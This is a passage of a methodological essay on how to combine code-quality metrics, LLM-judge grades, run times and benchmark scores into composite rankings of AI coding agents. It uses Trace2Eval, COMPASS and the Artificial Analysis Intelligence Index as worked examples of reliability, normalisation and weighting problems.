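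Welker, who had used the index for about eight years, recommends it as a guide to which code people should inspect. He compares two programs that print the words of "The Twelve Days of Christmas". The first scores slightly better when the index excludes comments, and the second scores better when it includes them, but neither score reflects the first program's misspelling of "eighth". People who use the index to choose which code to inspect will find such errors, but usually nobody inspects the code behind a leaderboard total.

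### Code metrics against people and defects

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, by Simone Scalabrino and colleagues, tested whether metrics like these predict how well people understand code. In the study, 46 participants tried to understand eight snippets each, which gave 324 evaluations. The researchers recorded whether participants thought they understood the code, how well they actually did, and how long they took. The extended study covered 121 metrics and had 444 evaluations from 63 developers (abstract in Never Work in Theory's *Three Papers on Readability*, 2021). None of the metrics captured understandability. Models that combined several metrics did somewhat better but were still far from practical use. The researchers had devised some of the 121 metrics themselves, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

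Other findings are slightly more encouraging. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) describes a reanalysis of Scalabrino's data in which some code features had a small but statistically significant correlation with understandability. Cognitive Complexity is a newer metric that scores each method from its syntax. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) describes it as apparently the only validated metric found to correlate positively with measures of comprehension.

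Commercial tools combine many such signals. CodeScene's Code Health looks for code smells (patterns that often indicate poor design, such as duplicated code or an overgrown class) and turns them into a score from 1 to 10. The coding benchmark COMPASS takes its quality component from CodeScene. In *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024) tested Code Health and its competitors on 304 Java files from five open-source projects. At least three professional developers had rated each file, and for 78% of the files, the majority opinion was that the file was maintainable. The researchers disclose that Tornhill founded CodeScene, Borg leads its research, and Ezzouhri was an intern there.

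The main statistic is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen maintainable file scores better than a randomly chosen unmaintainable one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| CodeScene's Code Health | 0.95 |
| Number of lines | 0.95 |
| Microsoft's Maintainability Index | 0.89 |
| SonarQube, estimated repair time | 0.86 |
| Average human expert | 0.83 |
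| SonarQube, repair time relative to file size | 0.60 |

Code Health and a line count both match the experts' consensus well. At the usual thresholds, Code Health caught 77% of the unmaintainable files and the line count caught 71%. Code Health can also be used to identify what to fix, as Borg and colleagues emphasise, but that doesn't help a benchmark that needs only a number. They also report that Code Health outperforms the average expert on the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), by 0.96 to 0.88. The average expert's score is easy to match, because labelling every file maintainable would also score 0.88.

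These results conflict with Scalabrino's less than they seem to. Borg and colleagues' benchmark consists of experts' opinions about whole files, and experts evidently dislike long files. Scalabrino's participants had to understand short snippets, where length is probably a weaker guide to difficulty. A metric could therefore do well in one study and fail in the other, so a designer has to decide which study is closer to the score's intended use.

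SonarQube did poorly largely because it divides the estimated time to repair every rule violation in a file by the estimated time to write the file, at roughly half an hour per line. One five-line class had three minor violations, with an estimated repair time of 35 minutes. That is 23% of the 150 minutes allowed for writing the class, so SonarQube gave it a D, although the experts considered it maintainable. Repair time alone did much better.

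The same division can mislead in comparisons of AI models. Sonar, which makes SonarQube, runs a leaderboard that reports maintainability as code smells per million lines. Suppose model A solves a task in 100 lines with 4 smells and model B solves it in 400 lines with 8. Model B looks twice as good per line, but its solution has twice as many smells and four times as much code. Issues per solved task would be a better component, since every model gets the same tasks.

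The favorable evidence on whether Code Health predicts later defects comes from CodeScene's own studies of proprietary software. According to Borg and colleagues' summary, files in the worst of the tool's three bands had 15 times as many defects as healthy files, and changes to them took 124% longer. Long files have more room for defects, so a designer would want to see the ratio for files of similar size. Valentina Lenarduzzi and colleagues found that the number of SonarQube violations in a file was unrelated to how long developers took to fix issues, and that SonarQube had the lowest precision of six tools, at 0.18. The summary of their studies used here also comes from CodeScene, which competes with SonarQube.

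### Language models as graders

Many benchmarks now use a language model to grade code against a rubric, a list of qualities with a description of what earns each grade. A model can detect problems that no formula covers, such as a misleading variable name. The benchmark's designer then has to show that the model's grades resemble those of experts.

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) sensibly settled the human grades before tuning the automated judge. Their benchmark has 129 tasks reconstructed from real requests to coding agents, and its rubric has 11 dimensions, each graded 0, 1 or 2. Two people first graded the same work independently, and the team revised the wording of the grades until the annotators agreed well enough. A third person then reviewed their grades and reasons, inspected the work and set a reference grade. The team then adjusted the instructions for the judge,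 a language model with access to the source code and to evidence from running the program, while keeping the reference grades, dimensions and weights fixed. If the team had kept revising the human grades while tuning the judge, agreement could have risen simply because the human grades had moved towards the judge's.

The final comparison covers 56 pieces of work. Shi and colleagues emphasise that the judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time, against 92.9% for the human annotators. This figure only concerns whether a grade was zero or not. Cohen's kappa, calculated on all three grades and corrected for chance, is much less flattering:

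| Dimension | Two people | Judge and people | Judge and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 0.622 | 0.283 | 0.287 |
| Architecture | 0.317 | 0.306 | 0.387 |
| Robustness | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Readability | 0.000 | −0.028 | −0.057 |
| Weighted mean of all 11 | 0.341 | 0.144 | 0.173 |

The annotators' mean kappa with the reference was 0.542, but this was probably raised by the fact that the person who set the reference had seen their grades. Comparing the second and third columns is fairer, and the judge still does worse there on average.

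On readability, the two people agreed no more than chance would predict, so the judge had no stable standard to match, and giving it better instructions is unlikely to help. Low kappa doesn't always mean careless grading. Two raters who each give a 2 to a random 90% of programs and a 1 to the rest will agree about 82% of the time, with a kappa near zero. But a component is little use for ranking if it gives nearly every program the same grade and disagrees with people about the exceptions. Four of the five code-quality dimensions (readability, robustness, complexity and repair cost) had a kappa between −0.057 and 0.013 with the reference. Together they make up 27.5% of the total weight.

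A rubric grader can do better on narrower questions, as ProjDevBench's judge did when it only had to check whether a program broke a specific rule.

Bias is a separate problem from disagreement. The Trace2Eval judge's grades averaged only 0.02 higher than the reference across the dimensions, but they were 0.16 too high on code execution and 0.18 too low on robustness. Since the scale runs from 0 to 2 and execution has a weight of 20%, the first error adds 1.6 points to a 100-point total. This doesn't affect the ranking if every agent gets the same 1.6 points, but a bias that favors some agents over others could. GLM-5.3-Flash graded the models in the main comparison, which included its relatives GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so a designer would want to check whether it grades its own family higher than people do.

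Shi and colleagues checked repeatability by having the judge collect evidence and grade each piece of work three times. Grades of 2, 2 and 1, for example, give a mean of 1.67 and a self-consistency of two thirds. The researchers don't treat self-consistency as a substitute for the comparison with people.

One defect can also lower an agent's score under several headings. The judge has instructions to avoid this, but the rubric makes it hard. Code execution has a weight of 20%, and three other dimensions with a combined weight of 20% also require evidence from a running program, so a single build error could affect 40% of the total. For example, GLM-5.2 wrote a login service that did not compile. It got 0 for execution, interface and information presentation, and 1 out of 2 for data authenticity and for robustness. After feedback, it repaired the build and added a login page, and its unweighted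 total rose from 46.97 to 98.49. The execution grade accounted for only 9 points of the roughly 52-point gain.

In the published sub-scores, requirement implementation is 2.0 points above code execution for all 19 combinations of model and harness, before and after revision. The gaps between the other dimensions within each group are also nearly constant, except when scores are close to 100. Eleven separately graded qualities would be unlikely to line up this way, so the table seems to contain about three pieces of information per model, one for each group. Moving weight from requirement implementation to code execution would change every model's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

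Shi and colleagues offer one more argument for their rubric, which is that agents scored higher when given the judge's complaints as instructions. Scores rose by 10.05 points on average, and every configuration gained more than it did when the agent was given the original request again. This raises Cronbach and Meehl's question about coaching, which is whether the work improved or only the score. Some of the work clearly improved, since the login service had failed to compile and now answered requests. But a higher readability grade from the same judge is weak evidence of improvement, because the judge's readability grades didn't track people's.

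### How noise gets into the total

If the components of a plain composite C have independent measurement errors, the variance of the composite's error is

σ²(C) = Σ w_i² σ_i²

where w_i is the weight of component i and σ_i is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose that test scores have a weight of 0.8 and an error of 1 point, while review scores have a weight of 0.2 and an error of 10 points. The error variance of the total is 0.64 + 4 = 4.64, which makes the standard deviation about 2.2 points. The review has a fifth of the weight and produces 86% of the error variance.

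Whether this matters depends on how much the agents really differ. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points on the tests and 3 on the review, with no correlation between the two. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects true differences. It is 25/26, or 0.96, for the tests alone and 16.36/21, or 0.78, for the composite, so adding the review makes the ranking less repeatable. The designer may still want to include the review, since it is meant to measure something the tests don't. But the review's reliability is 9/109, or 0.08. That much random error keeps its expected correlation with any outside outcome below the square root of its reliability, about 0.29.

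Grading everything three times and averaging the results would cut the review's error variance to a third and bring the composite's reliability back to 0.89. Averaging only reduces errors that differ from one grading to the next, so it wouldn't help if the judge misreads a particular framework every time.

The formula underestimates the error in the total when the same problem affects several components at once. Two components with weights of 0.2 each and independent errors of 10 points each add an error of 2.8 points to the total. If both errors come from the same cause, such as a test machine that sometimes fails to start the program, they add 4 points.

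### Evidence to collect before setting a weight

One pilot study can provide much of the necessary evidence. The designer could collect 60 programs that several agents wrote for tasks like those in the benchmark, all of which pass the tests. Experienced programmers would then make a small change to each, and the designer would record how long they take and whether the change works. The programmers shouldn't see the tool's score first, because seeing a metric can influence how people understand the code, an effect that *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* examines. With 60 programs, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.5, so a smaller pilot could easily miss a useful metric or make a useless one look useful.

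The metric then has to beat the number of lines. Suppose it correlates 0.50 with the time that programmers took, line count correlates 0.55, and the two correlate 0.90 with each other. The correlation between the metric and the time, with line count held constant, is

(0.50 − 0.55 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.55²)(1 − 0.90²)) = 0.01

This metric adds nothing beyond the line count, so the designer should use the line count under its own name or leave both out. A rubric grader passes the equivalent test if its grades agree with experts' grades about as well as the experts agree with each other, on work that nobody used to tune the grader's instructions. If the experts don't agree, the definition of what they are grading needs more work before anyone calibrates a grader.

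Some checks need no participants. Joining lines, adding empty comments or splitting a function at an arbitrary point should not improve a maintainability score, and an afternoon spent testing such edits would have exposed the main weakness of the Maintainability Index. Scoring the same programs several times shows how large a component's error is compared with the differences between agents. Deliberately breaking one thing, such as the build, shows how many component scores fall and by how much.

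A component that fails the check can still appear next to the total under a label that names only what it measures, such as "average function length" or "SonarQube findings per task". Readers who care about it can then use it, but it doesn't affect the maintainability ranking.

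## Put unlike components on a common scale

Components that pass these checks still come in different units. Pass rates are percentages, run times are in seconds, and a grader may score readability as 0, 1 or 2. Designers have to rescale these numbers before adding them, which statisticians call normalisation. Normalisation can change which system ranks first, and some numbers can't legitimately be added however they are rescaled.

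### Scale types and meaningful comparisons

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed classifying scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing anything they represent. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, describe three of his types:

| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | Safe comparisons |
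|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Hardness of minerals | Order, medians |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Also differences and arithmetic means |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, run time | Also ratios |

A statement is meaningful, in this technical sense, if no permitted change of scale can change whether it is true. The statement that 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice as hot as 40 is not meaningful, because in Celsius the same temperatures are 26.67 and 4.44, and the first is six times the second. A meaningful statement can still be false. The claim that someone's weight has grown a thousandfold in a year is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

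Rubric grades such as Trace2Eval's 0, 1 and 2 are ordinal unless someone shows otherwise, so anyone who averages them is assuming that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2. Suppose agent A gets 1, 1 and 1 on three tasks and agent B gets 0, 0 and 2. A's mean is 1 and B's is 0.67. But the grades only give an order, so the designer could have used 5 instead of 2 for the top grade. B's mean would then be 1.67, which is higher than A's. The medians would still be 1 for A and 0 for B.

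The type of a scale also depends on what the number is supposed to represent. A pass rate can't be transformed at all if it represents the share of tests a program passed, but it may be only ordinal if it represents coding ability. Going from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds of passing by 1.2, while the same five-point gain from 90% to 95% multiplies them by 2.1. We can't tell from the test results alone whether points or odds better reflect a gain in ability.

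### What would justify adding ordered qualities

The theory of conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964, gives conditions under which judgments of order alone justify adding components. Suppose maintainers can say which of two programs they prefer but can't put numbers on correctness or readability. If the programs vary across three levels of correctness (c₁, c₂, c₃) and three of readability (r₁, r₂, r₃), we can use the theory to test whether the maintainers' choices are consistent with a sum f(c) + g(r), where f and g assign a number to each level.

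One requirement is that if they prefer the more readable program at one level of correctness, they do so at every level. Another is double cancellation. Suppose they prefer a program with c₁ and r₂ to one with c₂ and r₁, and a program with c₂ and r₃ to one with c₃ and r₂. If the choices come from a sum, then

f(c₁) + g(r₂) > f(c₂) + g(r₁)

f(c₂) + g(r₃) > f(c₃) + g(r₂)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the common terms leaves f(c₁) + g(r₃) > f(c₃) + g(r₁), so the maintainers must also prefer c₁ with r₃ to c₃ with r₁. If they reliably don't, no additive formula fits their preferences. If this condition and some more technical ones hold, the maintainers' choices determine f and g as interval scales with a common unit, which gives the designer the exchange rate between correctness and readability.

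In the OECD handbook, the condition for an additive index of three or more components is preference independence, which means that the trade-off between any two components does not depend on the others. The handbook describes this as a very strong condition and mentions laboratory experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Trade-offs in code could easily violate the condition too. A team might give up a lot of speed for readability in a program it will maintain for years, but not in one that fails its tests and needs rewriting anyway.

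The psychologist Joel Michell has long objected that psychologists rarely run such tests. They assume that an attribute such as intelligence is a quantity and assign numbers to it without checking whether it has an additive structure, which is an empirical question. The objection also applies to averaged rubric grades. A designer could run a small version of the test by asking maintainers to rank nine programs, one for each combination of the levels above. People's judgments are noisy, so a single violation wouldn't mean much, but a consistent pattern of them would.

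### Four ways to rescale

Most composites use one of four methods, and each contains an assumption about what is worth the same as what.

| Method | Rescaled value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | The gap between the worst and best system is worth the same on every component |
| Standard score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | One standard deviation is worth the same on every component |
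| Rank | Position among the systems | Every step in the order is worth the same |
| Ratio to a baseline | x / baseline | x has a true zero, and equal proportions are worth the same |

Suppose three hypothetical agents are scored on tests and review, with equal weights. Agent A scores 80 on tests and 60 on review, B scores 70 and 80, and C scores 60 and 50. After min-max rescaling, B leads with an average of 0.75 to A's 0.67. Adding a fourth agent, D, with 65 on tests and 20 on review, raises A's average to 0.83 and leaves B's at 0.75. D comes last, but A now leads B even though neither agent's original scores have changed. This happens because D widens the range of review scores from 30 points to 60, which halves the amount each review point adds to the average.

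Standard scores have the same problem. Without D, A's 10-point lead on tests is 1.22 standard deviations and B's 20-point lead on review is 1.60. Adding D changes these leads to 1.35 and 0.92, and A overtakes B again.

Min-max scaling can also exaggerate small differences. If every agent passes between 94% and 96% of the tests, it stretches those 2 percentage points over the whole scale. Designers can avoid both problems by setting the endpoints independently of the data, for example at 0 and 100, so that adding an agent doesn't change them. The OECD handbook adds that components already expressed in the same kind of percentage may not need rescaling.

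Ranks stay the same under any change that keeps the order within a component, which makes them suitable for ordinal data, but they too depend on which other agents are in the pool. The handbook gives an example from Peter Fishburn, adapted here to agents. Seven components rank four agents. Three rank them Y, X, W, Z, two rank them X, W, Z, Y, and two rank them W, Z, Y, X. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for fourth, W gets 13, X gets 12, Y gets 11 and Z gets 6. If Z drops out and the points become 2, 1 and 0, the order of the other three reverses, with Y getting 8, X getting 7 and W getting 6.

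Comparisons based on ranks can also form a cycle over time. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, gives readings for three pollutants at three dates: 2, 6 and 3 at the first, 4, 4 and 4 at the second, and 1, 5 and 5 at the third. Two pollutants rise from the first date to the second, and two rise from the second to the third, yet two are lower at the third date than at the first. A leaderboard that compared each release of an agent only with the previous one could therefore report two improvements in a row even though the latest release was worse than the first on most components.

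Dividing by a baseline requires a scale with a true zero. Another example in the handbook is an index that divides each country's humidity and temperature by the highest country's values, then averages the two results. From one year to the next, one country's index rises very slightly with temperature in Celsius but falls with it in Fahrenheit. Run time does have a true zero, but the choice of baseline can still determine the winner.

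### Run times and the reference machine

Computer engineers argued about this in the 1980s. To compare machines, they would time several programs on each and divide the times by those of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned against taking the arithmetic mean of the results. Small invented numbers show why (lower is better throughout):

| | Machine P | Machine Q |
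|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 10 s | 20 s |
| Program 2 | 40 s | 25 s |
| Arithmetic mean, P as reference | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Arithmetic mean, Q as reference | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean, P as reference | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Geometric mean, Q as reference | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Total time | 50 s | 45 s |

With arithmetic means, each machine ranks first when it is the reference. Dividing by the reference time r gives each second of a program a weight of 1/r. A second on program 1 therefore counts four times as much as a second on program 2 when P is the reference, but 1.25 times as much when Q is.

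The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. The geometric mean of a machine's ratios equals the geometric mean of its own times divided by the geometric mean of the reference times. Changing the reference therefore scales every machine's result by the same factor, and P wins in both cases. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for this reason.

But Q finishes the two programs sooner. In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) argued that the ultimate measure of a machine's performance is the time it needs for a given amount of work, and that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper that compares three processors on two programs, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. One processor takes 10 seconds on the first program and 80 on the second. It has the longest weighted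 arithmetic mean time, 38 seconds, but the shortest weighted geometric mean, 23.0 seconds. Smith advised calculating the total first and then dividing by the reference.

Speeds need a different average. In Smith's example, one computer runs one program at 100 million operations per second and another at 0.1 million, while a second computer runs both at 5 million. The first computer's arithmetic mean speed is about ten times the second's, but the first takes 1,001 seconds to do work that the second does in 40. Smith recommends the harmonic mean, which equals total operations divided by total time when the programs are the same size.

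Smith is right if the benchmark's programs, in those proportions, are the work somebody needs done. In a benchmark of AI-written code, though, the designer often chooses the size of the inputs. Suppose a larger input makes program 1 take ten times as long on both machines. The totals become 140 seconds for P and 225 for Q, so P now also wins on total time, but only because the designer chose a larger input. The geometric means relative to either machine do not change.

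A drawback of the geometric mean is that cutting one task's running time from 2 milliseconds to 1 counts as much as cutting another's from 2 hours to 1. I would use total time when the workload is known and the geometric mean when the input sizes are arbitrary.

### When only a geometric mean will do

Welsch illustrates the same issue outside computing with two kinds of pollution in the Netherlands. Between two years, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 and phosphorus rose from 306 to 310, each in its own unit. Their arithmetic mean fell from 258 to 255. If phosphorus is expressed in a unit one-tenth the size, the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls in both cases, because changing the unit multiplies both years' geometric means by the same factor.

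Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, proved a general theorem about such cases. It has four conditions:

- Every component has a ratio scale and takes only positive values.
- The unit of each component can change independently of the others.
- The index is continuous, so tiny changes in a component don't make it jump.
- A rise in any one component always raises the index.

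Then the only rankings that survive every change of units are those given by

x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

with positive weights, which is a weighted geometric mean when the weights add up to 1. János Aczél and Fred Roberts had published a related result in 1989. If the index also has a ratio scale, treats all components alike and equals x whenever every component equals x, it has to be the ordinary geometric mean.

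Other combinations of scales leave fewer options. According to Welsch, the arithmetic mean requires components that share a unit, although their zero points may differ. If the components have interval scales whose units and zero points can all change independently, the ranking is stable only if it depends on a single component. The same is true when an index combines an interval-scale component, such as temperature, with a ratio-scale one, such as the weight of a pollutant.

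These results apply when nothing favors one unit over another, but outside knowledge can change that. For example, a kiloton of phosphorus over-fertilises water about as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen. An index that uses this ratio gives the same ranking in tons as in pounds. Cloud prices could provide a similar ratio for run time and memory. Correctness and readability have no such ratio, so designers who fix the endpoints of both scales are deciding how much readability makes up for a given loss of correctness.

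The theorem also doesn't cover pass rates, whose unit is fixed. With pass rates, the geometric mean can reverse a ranking depending on whether the designer counts passes or failures. Suppose one agent passes 90% and 50% of the tests on two tasks, and another passes 68% on both. The second agent has the higher geometric mean for passes, 68% against 67.1%. But the first agent has the lower geometric mean for failures, 22.4% against 32%, so it wins if the designer counts those instead. The arithmetic mean favors the first agent both ways, with 70% against 68% for passes and 30% against 32% for failures.

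### Inside the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results in its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, from November 2026, as a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories, each weighted 25%: Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General. Coding consists of FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15% of the index, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% and has 66 tasks for agents working from a command line.

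Nearly all the components are percentages of some kind. The main exception is AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects with a weight of 15%. Its result is an Elo rating, the kind chess players have, which comes largely from comparing two models' work on the same task. Only differences between Elo ratings have a meaning. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The zero point is arbitrary, and Artificial Analysis sets it by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, a rating of 1000. It then rescales the ratings with

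clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

where "clamp" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. A rating of 500 or less therefore earns nothing, GPT-5.5 gets 0.25, and 2500 earns full marks.

Between those limits, an extra 100 Elo points adds 100/2000 = 0.05, or 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. With a weight of 15%, that raises the index by 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points. FrontierCode has the same weight, so a gain of 100 Elo points in office work offsets a loss of 5 points on FrontierCode. On Terminal-Bench, it offsets a loss of 7.5 points, or about five of the 66 tasks.

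These exchange rates depend on the divisor of 2000 as much as on the published weights. Suppose one model leads another by 100 Elo points, trails it by 7 points on FrontierCode and equals it on everything else. The second model is ahead by 0.30 index points. If the divisor were 1000, the Elo lead would be worth 1.5 points and the first model would be ahead by 0.45. Artificial Analysis says that a fixed range keeps the contributions stable over time, and that it may change the range so the benchmark keeps separating models. Both are sensible reasons for having a fixed range, but neither helps decide how much office work should count relative to code.

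The formula respects the interval scale as long as its endpoints move with the ratings. If Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 a rating of 1600, it would have to subtract 1100 instead of 500. Changes in the distances between models are harder to notice. In September 2026 the company began fitting the ratings with a statistical model that allows for differences in the quality of the judges. It reported that the scores shifted but the order stayed largely the same. That is reassuring for anyone who reads only the AA-Briefcase ranking, but a composite also uses the distances. A refit that widened every gap by 20% would leave the ranking intact and increase AA-Briefcase's influence on the index by 20%.

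Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights many of the same benchmarks differently for each profession, according to how often each capability comes up in its tasks. Coding makes up 15% of the Engineering Index, half as much as knowledge of fields such as civil and electrical engineering. Someone choosing a coding agent would learn more from the FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench scores than from either total.

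### Comparing scores across versions

The Intelligence Index kept its name through 2026 while its contents changed. Its coding part went through these stages:

| Version | Coding weight | Coding benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | 25% | Terminal-Bench Hard, SciCode |
| 4.1 (June) | 24% | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%), SciCode (8%) |
| 4.2 (September) | 20% | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (10%), SciCode (10%) |
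| 4.3 (September) | 20% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), SciCode (10%) |
| 5.0 (October) and 5.0.1 (November) | 25% | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |

Coding had the same weight at the end of the year as at the start, but its tasks had changed. The index had dropped SciCode, which tests scientific programming in Python. Terminal-Bench had a new set of tasks and, from version 4.3, a new harness. Other categories changed just as much. GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, had the largest weight in version 4.1, at 20%. Its weight fell to 10% in version 4.2, and version 5.0 removed it.

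Some of these changes were hard to avoid. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, from version 4.1 because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models. Keeping it would have preserved continuity but retained a component that had almost no effect on the ranking.

New weights can change how two models compare even when the benchmarks stay the same. Suppose one model scores 10 points higher than another on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 10 points lower on SciCode. Those two differences would give it a lead of 0.8 index points in version 4.1 and no lead in version 4.2.

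Changing the graders can also shift scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1, which replaced the models that grade three of the benchmarks and updated another benchmark's tasks and grader. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Claude Fable 5 had led version 4.1 in June with a score of 60, and Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August with 63. From the two announcements alone, a reader can't tell how much of that 3-point difference is progress. The company updated all the scores on its site to the new version, which solves the problem there, but not for people who kept the old numbers.

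Removing easy questions also changes a component's scale. Version 5.0 replaced CritPt, a physics benchmark, with 40 of the 70 problems in its revised edition. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 problems that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose two models both solve those 30, but one solves 20 of the remaining 40 and the other solves 10. They score 71% and 57% on all 70 problems, but 50% and 25% on the harder 40, where the first model's score is twice the second's. The component kept its weight of 10%, so each remaining problem is worth 0.25 index points, compared with 0.14 if all 70 had counted.

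When price statisticians update the basket of goods behind an inflation rate, they often price both the old and new baskets for the same period to link the two series. Designers who revise a coding score can do the same by publishing both versions for a set of models. If the old and new scores lie close to a straight line, readers can convert one into the other. But if the two versions rank the models differently, no conversion will reconcile them, and the designers should start a new series.

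## Set the weights and find out what they do

Once the components are on a common scale, the designer has to decide how much each one counts. In a weighted sum, the weights set how large a gain on one component makes up for a loss on another. Most readers instead take them as statements of importance, so that a weight of 0.2 on quality means that quality is a fifth of what matters. A component's effect on the ranking can differ from what either reading suggests.

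### A weight in a sum is an exchange rate

In ProjDevBench, 4 points of review offset 1 point of execution because the weights were 0.2 and 0.8. In any weighted sum, the number of points on component r that offset the loss of one point on component j is

S = w_j / w_r

*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) objects on these grounds to the usual way of building country indices, in which designers give the largest weights to the components they consider most important and then add up the weighted components.

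The difference matters in practice because exchange rates, unlike importance, depend on units. In one of Munda and Nardo's examples, a loss of one percentage point of protected species offsets a gain of 100 million euros in GDP. If the designer switches to GDP per person, the same trade-off might be one point for 100 euros. The ratio of the two weights then has to change by a factor of a million, even though nobody's view of how much species or GDP matters has changed.

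Munda and Nardo accept weights for a sum only if they come from asking people directly about trade-offs. Suppose a buyer says that an agent with 80 on correctness and 60 on quality is just as good as one with 75 on correctness and 70 on quality. Five points of correctness are then worth ten of quality, so correctness needs twice the weight. If the buyer also says that a point of correctness is worth four points of speed, the weights for correctness, quality and speed are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

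The designer can check these answers by asking whether the buyer would give up 1 point of quality for 2 of speed, as the answers imply. If the buyer refuses, or wants a different rate when both agents score around 40, no single set of weights describes the buyer's preferences. Hardly anyone uses this method, probably because it is laborious, as Munda and Nardo admit, and assumes that the scores are certain.

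Weights can express importance under a different rule, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. The designer compares two agents at a time and gives each the full weight of every component on which it does better. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo point out in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* that this rule needs no normalisation, since only the order on each component counts, but this also means that a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 50.

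### How much a component really counts

A component on which all the agents get the same score can't affect their order, whatever its weight. To find out how much a component does affect the differences between totals, take the variance of the composite C = Σ w_i x_i. The variance of C is its covariance with itself, so we can split it into one term per component:

var(C) = Σ w_i cov(x_i, C)

Dividing each term by var(C) gives the effective weight of that component:

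e_i = w_i cov(x_i, C) / var(C)

The effective weights add up to 1. A component's effective weight grows with its nominal weight, its spread and its correlation with the other components. It can be negative if the component tends to be low when the total is high.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace this measure to psychometric work by Stanley and Wang around 1970. They prefer another measure, the main effect, partly because it is never negative. A component's main effect is the share of the total's variance that would disappear, on average, if that component were fixed. When the component's relationship with the total is linear, the main effect equals their squared correlation. Main effects can add up to more than 1 when components are correlated.

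The article gives the example of a dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration, weighting each by a third. If the scores are uncorrelated and publications have a variance of 7 while the others have a variance of 1, publications account for 7/9 of the variance of the average, and the others for 1/9 each. (The article prints 1/63 for the other two, apparently by mistake, since its own formula gives 1/9.) Standardising all three scores would fix this. But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, those two each have a main effect of 0.66, against 0.23 for publications. The effective weights differ less, at 39% each against 23%.

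Published rankings have the same problem. The 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement* gave employers' opinions a weight of 10% and the ratio of staff to students 20%. When Saltelli and colleagues rescaled the main effects to add up to 100%, employers' opinions accounted for 24% and the staff ratio for 9%. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the nominal weights ran from 11% to 33%, yet Paruolo and colleagues found that all four components had main effects of about 0.8. Countries that did well on one component usually did well on the rest, so the weights were "little more than cosmetic". The worst mismatch was in the Sustainable Society Index, where two parts with equal weights had main effects of about two thirds and less than a tenth.

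Adjusting the weights often can't fix this. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would make the main effects match the importance the designers had declared. For four of the five indices they tried, at least one weight had to be negative. With a negative weight, a university would lose points for doing better on something the ranking is meant to reward.

### COMPASS, with three equal weights

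Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, tested three models on 50 problems from programming contests run by the company Codility. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem. Correctness is the share of ordinary tests that a solution passed, and efficiency is the share it passed of tests with large inputs and strict time limits. Quality is CodeScene's score, rescaled to a maximum of 100. The composite is the plain average of the three. Much better models have since replaced these, but their scores are convenient for showing what equal weights do:

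| Model | Correctness | Efficiency | Quality | Average | Average after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.2 | 35.4 | 92.3 | 66.6 | −0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 0.71 |
| O4-Mini-High | 95.6 | 93.0 | 89.2 | 92.6 | 0.09 |

(The published composites are 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than these averages, but the order is the same.)

The models' efficiency scores span almost 58 points and their quality scores span 4, so the effective weights are far from a third each. The last column of the next table uses the correlations and standard deviations that Meaden and colleagues report for individual solutions.

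| Component | Nominal weight | Effective weight, three model averages | Effective weight, individual solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 33% | 30% | 39% |
| Efficiency | 33% | 72% | 59% |
| Quality | 33% | −2% | 3% |

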